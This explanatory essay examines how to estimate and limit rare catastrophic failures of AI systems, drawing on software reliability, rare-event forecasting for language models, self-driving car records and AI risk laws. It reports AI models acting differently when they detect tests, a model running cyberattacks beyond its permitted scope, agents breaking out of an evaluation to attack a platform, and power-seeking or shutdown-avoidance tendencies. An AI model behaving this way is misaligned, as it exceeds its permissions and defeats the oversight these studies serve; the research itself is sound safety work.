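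They also considered evidence other than test runs, such as good engineering practice and extrapolation from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Combining several kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one kind does, but they thought it still couldn't support a claim as strong as 10^-9.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected running several separately written programs together as a way around the problem. The reliability calculation would require the programs to fail independently, and confirming their independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

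According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Starting with some confidence

Most developers know something about a system's safety before they test it. If they already have good reason to think it is safe, they should need fewer tests without a failure to confirm it. Researchers at City University in London, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to use this prior confidence. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

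Suppose engineers are 99 percent confident that version A has no defect that could cause a severe failure, but have no idea how often such a defect would cause one if it existed. After n clean tasks, the worst remaining possibility is a defect that strikes about once in n tasks. One that struck much more often would probably have shown up already, and one that struck much less often would do less damage. If θ is the engineers' confidence that there is no defect, and is close to 1, the expected failure rate is at most about

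0.37 × (1 − θ) / (θ × n)

With θ at 0.99, one clean year brings the expected rate below 4 in 10 billion, which is better than version A's estimate of one in a billion. With θ at 0.9, the same year brings it down only to about 4 in a billion. These are average rates, so they are weaker claims than 95 percent bounds, but expected harm is calculated from the average.

Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the 99 percent, which no practical amount of testing can establish. The claim is also hard to apply to a language model. A conventional program may have no bug of a certain kind, but a language model picks its words at random from a range of possibilities, so almost any output has some chance of appearing. An assessor could instead claim that the failure rate is very probably below some tiny figure, but would then need evidence for that figure.

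### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. Counting failures ignores that probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use such probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

They start with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour, and turn it into a score:

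ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest scores follow a predictable pattern. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

log S ≈ a × ψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. The highest score among n queries is roughly the score that 1 in n queries exceeds, so they set S, the fraction of queries above a given score, to 1/n. The forecast for the highest score is then −(log n + b) / a.

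Suppose 1 query in 100 has at least a 10^-6 chance of producing the behaviour, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10^-4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If that trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. These estimates would give a developer some warning even if none of 1,000 test queries had produced the behaviour.

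To check the method, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The queries asked four Claude models how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. However, the average error of Jones and colleagues' method was a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

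The researchers also gave a model many different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer writes) and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when the model had never favoured the bad answer in the test, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

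These deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Version A does 10 million tasks in a year, which is 10,000 times the size of a 1,000-query test, so we would have to extrapolate ten times further. A service with a billion tasks a day would exceed the tested range on its first day.

### When the forecast is too low

The method also assumes that the test contains the kinds of queries that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) checked this on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

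Their analysis separates random error from two problems that depend on the model. First, the highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Second, a dangerous kind of prompt may be too rare to appear in the test, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of 10 billion will contain about 100. Fitting the line differently to the ordinary prompts can't show how the model responds to the dangerous ones.

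Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. When they trained without a safeguard against making the model riskier, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. They also warn that a model trained to score well on a measure of risk may learn to do so without becoming safer.

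### Making failures common enough to count

Another group of methods makes rare failures happen more often in the test, then corrects the estimate for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why making each request once is not enough. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when asked 10,000 times each.

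To avoid so many repetitions, the researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a second version that is more willing to do harm. They sample answers from that version and give each harmful one a weight:

weight = (chance that the original gives this answer) / (chance that the altered version gives it)

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate using answers from an altered version that fails more often. It weights each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered version's, counts harmless answers as zero, and averages over all the answers. If half of the altered version's answers are harmful and the original is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those, the estimate is 0.5 / 10,000, or 1 in 20,000. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

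That reduces the testing needed, but not nearly enough to confirm a rate of one in a billion directly. The researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples, so an estimate of one in a billion relies on the method working far below the range where they tested it. If the original model fails in a way that the altered version rarely does, the estimate will usually miss it. The tester also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful.

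Other papers from 2026 vary the approach. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered version, and repeatedly shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end badly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps importance sampling and focuses on finding where the original model's own failures lie. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a stage for studying what the rare outputs have in common, which may help a developer prevent them.

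Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately producing severe failures can be dangerous. Sampling a rude reply is harmless, but an altered agent that readily attacks computer systems needs very secure containment.

### Why a test rate is not a deployment rate

All of these estimates depend on which inputs the tester uses, and small changes to an input can greatly change the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but an estimated 19 percent chance of answering one of the rewordings.

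Ordinary users would come across a dangerous query by accident, but an attacker would look for one. Suppose one query in a million has a 10 percent chance of causing a severe failure and the rest have none. A random query then has a one in 10 million chance of causing a severe failure, and a test of a million random queries would probably find none. An attacker who discovers the dangerous query and sends it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of causing at least one. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk from that attacker, and after the query appears on a public forum, it no longer describes ordinary use either.

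The model may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. If it detects nine in ten test tasks and behaves perfectly on those, only the remaining tenth are evidence about deployment, so version A would need 30 billion clean tasks instead of 3 billion. If it detects every test, no number of clean tasks can show how rarely it fails in deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, faced this problem in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model carried out a complete cyberattack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure was 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. The tests were all simulated, and the institute said the main limitation of its results was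 that the model might have noticed this.

It isn't obvious which way that would bias the figure. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nothing real is at stake. The institute had also switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. The chance of a successful attack per real task is roughly a product:

(chance that a task offers such an opportunity) × (chance that the model takes it) × (chance that the safeguards fail)

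The 29.2 percent estimates only the middle factor. If one task in a million offers the opportunity and the safeguards fail one time in 1,000, the product of the three factors is about 3 in 10 billion. If one task in 1,000 offers it and the safeguards fail one time in ten, the product is about 3 in 100,000. A developer can't determine from the simulation which figure is closer to the truth.

The comparison between models is still useful, because all three presumably faced similar conditions. GPT-5.5's clean result would have been a bad guide to how its successors behaved, so a safety case for a new model can't simply rely on the old model's record. The institute used information from earlier incidents to design its tests, and said that finding kinds of failure no previous model had shown remains an open problem.

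Some of those incidents happened during testing. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. A developer planning to run billions of tests of a dangerous ability should therefore count those tests as exposure too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a developer finds a way around all these difficulties and concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of disaster if the developer's argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake, and the overall chance has to include that possibility:

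P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means the argument is sound. Suppose P(X | A), the developer's figure, is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall chance of disaster is about 1,000 times the developer's figure. Making the calculation more precise would hardly change the overall chance.

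A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the calculation, the model of the particular situation or the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts who understood the theory and knew that lives were at stake, but they expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model.

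Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for an American collider, the RHIC, put the risk from one kind of exotic matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step implies about a 0.3 percent chance that at least one was wrong. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, and nobody would be here to notice if it hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this five years after the collider started running and concluded that the risk was even lower.

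The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider was that it might create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds of such a disaster, though Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the risk, gave a probability of less than 10^-40 at a conference. If the argument behind that figure has even a one in a million chance of being flawed, the figure adds practically nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on what might happen if the argument is wrong.

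Ord and colleagues therefore asked how low that second term would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then

P(X | not A) × P(not A) < 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^-7

If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 percent. They thought anyone who claimed it was that low should provide an argument.

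That argument may be easier to provide than they suggest, because most mistakes in a safety report wouldn't mean that black holes are dangerous. The safety case for the collider also had several layers, each protecting against an error in the ones before it. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate should also be unable to shed their electric charge, and natural collisions would then have produced charged ones that destroyed stars we can still see. If that argument failed too, the survival of very dense stars implied that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

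Ord and colleagues argue that the formula wouldn't forbid every action, even though no argument is ever certain. For example, nobody has a plausible account of how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Doubting the formula doesn't help much either. Even someone who is 90 percent sure that the original one in a billion should be taken at face value ends up with about one in 10 million.

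An AI safety case has less supporting evidence to draw on than the collider's did. No equivalent experiment has occurred in nature, and a model that already has a dangerous ability may do harm if the argument for its safeguards is wrong. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective of a chance below 10^-7 a year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose the developer's argument implies a chance of 10^-8, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 1,000. The total is then about 10^-5, or 100 times the objective, and even reducing the 10^-8 to zero would not meet the objective. The same formula applies to developers' published arguments that catastrophe is unlikely.

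The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also change the choice between versions A and B. Suppose each version would fail severely about once a year if the argument for it were wrong. If A's argument has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and B's has a 1 percent chance, B is worth about 39 million dollars a year more than A. If those chances are swapped, A is worth about 41 million more, even though its estimated failure rate is still ten times as high. The company should therefore care more about which argument is sounder than about which estimate is lower.

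A developer can strengthen an argument by having outsiders repeat the calculations and look for mistakes, or by adding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 percent chance of being wrong have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being wrong. But if one argument is that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the other is that it wouldn't use one, and both rely on tests the model might recognise as tests, a single mistake could invalidate both.

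## Is it enough for a self-driving car to be safer than people on average?

Self-driving cars are probably the AI systems whose average safety is easiest to measure. Human drivers crash often enough to provide a baseline, police have recorded their crashes for decades, and a single crash rarely kills more than a few people. The largest American robotaxi company, Waymo, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. Regulators have still restricted driverless cars, or pressed companies to change them, because of faults that hardly affected average safety.

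### Two standards

A self-driving car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would over the same miles. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, instead defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances, even if the car causes little harm overall.

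Suppose h_1, h_2 and so on are the expected harms per mile from each hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian or stopping on a railway line, and H is the total for human drivers. A positive risk balance requires

h_1 + h_2 + … < H

The absence of unreasonable risk works more like a separate limit on each hazard:

h_1 ≤ L_1, h_2 ≤ L_2, …

A car that is excellent at junctions but drives into roadworks can be safer than people on average and still exceed the limit set for a particular hazard. A car can also stay within the limit for each of hundreds of small hazards and still cause more harm in total than people do.

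### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with police-reported human crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which something touches a Waymo that isn't parked, whoever was at fault.

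| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

The intervals are based on the counts in the table and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they leave out errors in the benchmark, which could be larger than the uncertainty the intervals show. For example, Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

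In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger checked the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 percent rarer, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The result varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

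The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS comparison. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways, where people have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, and they often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a collision. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries.

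Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that partly addresses this objection. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

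### Deaths are harder to count

The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. By the rule of three, 275 million miles without a death would show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If the cars were 20 percent safer, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it.

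Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly RAND's first figure, but not without a death. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, none apparently Waymo's fault. The first two seem to have happened within those 271.3 million miles. At RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about three deaths over that distance. Two deaths are consistent with a true rate anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to more than double it. Even if Waymo wasn't at fault, these deaths count in the comparison, because the human rate also includes crashes that the driver couldn't have avoided.

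Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately, so for now it relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations help show whether the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crashes people usually cause, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of mistakes that only a computer would make.

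RAND's estimate of billions of miles also depends on the improvement being small. If Waymo's cars are involved in 80 percent fewer deaths than human-driven cars, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer. Waymo reported in March 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that total by early 2028. Those miles would combine many versions of the software, so they would be weaker evidence about the newest one.

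### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In September 2023 it reported 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

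Another driver was at least partly responsible for the first impact, but a person who had just run someone over would normally stop and look before moving the car again. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars and estimated that, without the fix, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. By Cruise's estimate, the fault would have caused such crashes at 5 to 50 percent of the human rate, so a fleet that kept it could still have had a positive risk balance.

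Cruise's account to regulators made things much worse. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision and said the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise replied that its staff had played the whole video, but an inquiry it commissioned found that they hadn't pointed out the dragging and that a poor internet connection had interrupted some showings. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company then cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

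Regulators learn about a new system mostly from its developer. Once they had reason to think Cruise was withholding the worst facts, they had less reason to trust its favourable safety average, because Cruise had supplied that too.

### School buses, freeways and railway lines

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses, once just after a child had crossed in front. At least five happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. In December Waymo filed a recall of more than 3,000 cars, which meant updating their software again. More violations followed, and federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

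None of the 19 cases hurt anyone, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. In Austin up to June 2026, Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes and 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

California later intervened on similar grounds. In 2026, the state banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that Waymo's cars had entered work zones and tried to get round a police roadblock, which the state considered an immediate danger to the public. About a week after the ban, a Waymo in San Diego stopped on a railway line as the barriers came down. The two passengers got out, and the car reversed through a barrier. Again,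 nobody was hurt. The ban let Waymo keep operating on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strong.

### The case against relying on the average

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known critic of judging self-driving cars by their average safety. According to Infobae, he thinks companies can use dashboards of aggregate figures as publicity that plays down rare but troubling incidents. His broader argument, developed partly with the legal scholar William Widen, is about what even a perfectly accurate average would leave out.

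Self-driving cars can reduce total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis driving the same miles would kill 20 people in cars and 50 pedestrians. Deaths would fall by 30 percent, but pedestrians, who gain least from the service, would be 25 percent more likely to die. Waymo's figures show no such shift, since injuries to pedestrians have fallen more than injuries overall, but that doesn't guarantee the same result for other companies.

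Koopman and Widen also argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A motorist who runs a red light and kills someone can't defend himself by pointing to 30 years of safe driving. If a company could use its fleet's average safety record as a defence, a victim would have less protection from a negligent machine than from a negligent person. This is an argument about responsibility, so more driving data could not refute it. It is more relevant to who should pay for a crash than to whether the cars should be on the road.

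The objection about repeated faults is the most relevant to AI in general. One human driver illegally passing a school bus doesn't make the next driver more likely to do it, but when a Waymo does it, every car with the same software may do it in the same situation until engineers fix the fault. Austin's school police noted that most people ticketed for passing a bus don't do it again. American recall law already requires manufacturers to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, however safe their cars are overall.

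None of this necessarily conflicts with minimising expected harm. A positive risk balance compares the fleet with human drivers, but after engineers find a fault, the company is choosing whether to repair it. If the repair is cheap, minimising expected harm means making it, even if the cars are already 82 percent safer than human drivers.

### The cost of waiting

People who want to deploy early reply that human drivers keep killing people while engineers try to perfect the cars. In 2017 Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the US allowed driverless cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. This was because the cars started saving lives sooner and improved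 faster with the extra driving experience. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

The RAND model assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10 percent safer. RAND had earlier calculated that confirming even a 20 percent reduction in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, so a government that followed the policy might easily approve cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. The model also leaves out backlash. A company can lose its permits after one terrible crash, as Cruise did, and its cars then can't save any lives.

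Delay also does less harm when it is narrow. Waymo estimated in March 2026 that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year, so shutting down the whole fleet for a month would lead to about four more. The Austin school district asked only that Waymo stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school until it had fixed the fault, and Waymo declined. Austin accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's miles. If the benefits are spread evenly over those miles, stopping for four hours on each of 180 school days would lead to one more serious-injury crash every three or four years. At the rate the district observed, Waymo's cars would illegally pass about 57 stopped school buses in a school year. Stopping would therefore have reduced expected harm if more than about 1 in 200 of those passes would have seriously injured a child. Nobody knows the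 true figure, so it isn't obvious that Waymo was right to decline, even with its excellent average safety record.

### Rules that use both standards

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. Koopman led its drafting. The developer states its claims about safety and attaches indicators with thresholds to them. One claim might be that the car yields to stopped school buses, and the indicator would be how often it fails to. If the cars fail more often than the threshold allows, the claim is wrong and the developer has to investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard sets no crash rate that a car must beat. The developer can include a positive risk balance among its claims, but can't use it to cancel out a failed claim.

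In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo says its top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company divides hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operations, and sets criteria for each before it releases new software. Some criteria cover total crash risk, and others cover conduct in particular situations. In some tests, Waymo compares its software with a human driver who is sober and always watching the road, which is a tougher standard than the average driver. It says that the published crash comparison is a check on the safety case after release and doesn't by itself establish that the cars are safe enough. The school bus case shows that a company can set criteria for both total crash risk and particular situations and still miss a hazard.

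Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that roads are safer overall because of them. The first test is stricter than being safer than the average driver. Suppose impaired or distracted people drive a tenth of all miles and cause half of all crashes. The remaining drivers then crash about 44 percent less often than average, so a car that is 20 percent better than average would make roads safer but still fail the first test. The Act also requires vehicles to drive legally, including around school buses and at red lights, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It makes it a crime for companies to give regulators false or incomplete safety information.

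### From cars to general-purpose AI

A positive risk balance can be shown only when people already cause the harm at a known rate. Clerks and programmers make mistakes, so a company can sensibly ask whether an AI agent makes fewer. The severe failures in a safety case often have no such baseline. Hardly any office workers have ever helped start a pandemic, and an agent that makes 80 percent fewer errors than office workers could still be far more likely to help start one.

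Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is also based on 183 injury crashes, whereas severe failures are too rare to measure this way. Even for cars, the average covers only crashes that happen one at a time. Waymo operates about 4,000 vehicles, and a faulty update or an attacker that made them all fail at once could kill more people than all of the company's crashes so far. Its 271 million miles of driving provide almost no evidence about the risk of such a failure.

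Driving is also unusually well recorded. Police and insurers record crashes by human drivers, and US law makes robotaxi companies report theirs. Even so, IIHS had to read hundreds of reports by hand, and could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published its driverless mileage. AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure like the mile, and a user may never find out that an agent has leaked a password or planted an error in code.

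Several practices from driving don't depend on good statistics, though. A developer can treat a harmless violation as evidence of a dangerous fault. If an agent deletes a worthless file that it had no permission to touch, the loss is trivial, but every copy of the agent may do the same to a hospital's records. The developer can stop the agent from deleting files and leave the rest of the service running, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on city streets. Such a restriction keeps most of the average benefit, so the developer can justify it without first estimating how often the fault would lead to disaster.

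## What limits on catastrophic risk do AI laws and company policies set?

California could restrict Waymo's cars after watching them break traffic rules, because the violations did little harm. But if a model can help someone start a pandemic, the first violation anyone notices may be the pandemic itself. Legislators and AI companies have therefore tried to set limits in advance. Most of these limits concern how bad an outcome would be or how capable a model is, and hardly any set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

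### Compute, capability and risk

The easiest limit to check is a compute threshold, which applies once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 operations. Developers can predict how much computing a model will need before training starts, but this is a poor guide to danger because models can take the same computing to train and have very different safeguards.

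A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws in California and Europe, sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. Developers can test whether a model gives this kind of help, though not perfectly.

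A risk threshold limits the harm itself, for example by allowing at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for a decision, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to depend on. They would use compute thresholds to select models for closer review, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards.

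Versions A and B of the agent could have taken the same amount of computing to train and have the same dangerous abilities, even though A fails severely ten times as often. In that case, only a risk threshold could distinguish them.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies choose a risk threshold first and use it to set their capability thresholds. Companies would do this with a risk model, which describes the ways a capability could lead to harm.

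Suppose a company will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more, and its analysts expect 20 groups to attempt one in a year with the model's help. The model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill at which experts think a model would raise the chance by that much. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from getting any help, the company can release a more skilled model, one that raises the chance of success by up to 1 in 20,000 for each group that gets through.

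But if there are 200 such groups, a model just under the capability threshold carries ten times the risk the company meant to accept, and testing the model won't reveal this. A threshold can also be needlessly strict. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to focus much more on whether a capability could lead to disaster than on how likely that was. That approach may overstate the risk if attackers can't get access to the model or if society's defences have improved.

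The company must also decide which harms count towards the limit and over what period. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company with separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber attacks likewise has to make each one stricter than its limit for the total. A limit that covers only the 12 months after release would exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to build, even though it would fit the business calendar.

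### Should the number decide?

A company that has spent heavily on a finished model has a strong incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit beforehand makes that conclusion harder to reach. Measuring risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also help a company divide its safety budget sensibly. If it sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, it may unknowingly tolerate a hundred times as much risk from one as from the other. A regulator that limits risk doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can invent better or cheaper ones.

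Koessler and colleagues worry most about the quality of the estimates. There are few past incidents to draw on, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A numerical limit also rewards a company for producing low estimates. One remedy they mention is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor controls the result. People will also disagree about how much to value future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already settle those questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

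They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto, or bring in outside testers. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient based on its own risk estimates, if the model's benefits are large or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates.

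That last exception seems too generous. There are good reasons to distrust nearly every estimate of a rare catastrophe, and a company will look hardest for them when the estimate counts against a release. It would be better for an unreliable estimate to trigger notice to a regulator with a veto, because someone other than the company would then decide how far to trust it. Koessler and colleagues themselves think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the thresholds.

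### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage these risks.

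The law doesn't set a permitted probability. The word "material" presumably excludes far-fetched risks, but a developer could dispute whether it covers a yearly chance of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The owner of version A would have to describe how it handles A's severe failures, which cost about a billion dollars, but the law doesn't make A's 1 percent chance too high or B's 0.1 percent low enough. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation, a tenth of the extra money A earns in a year compared with B.

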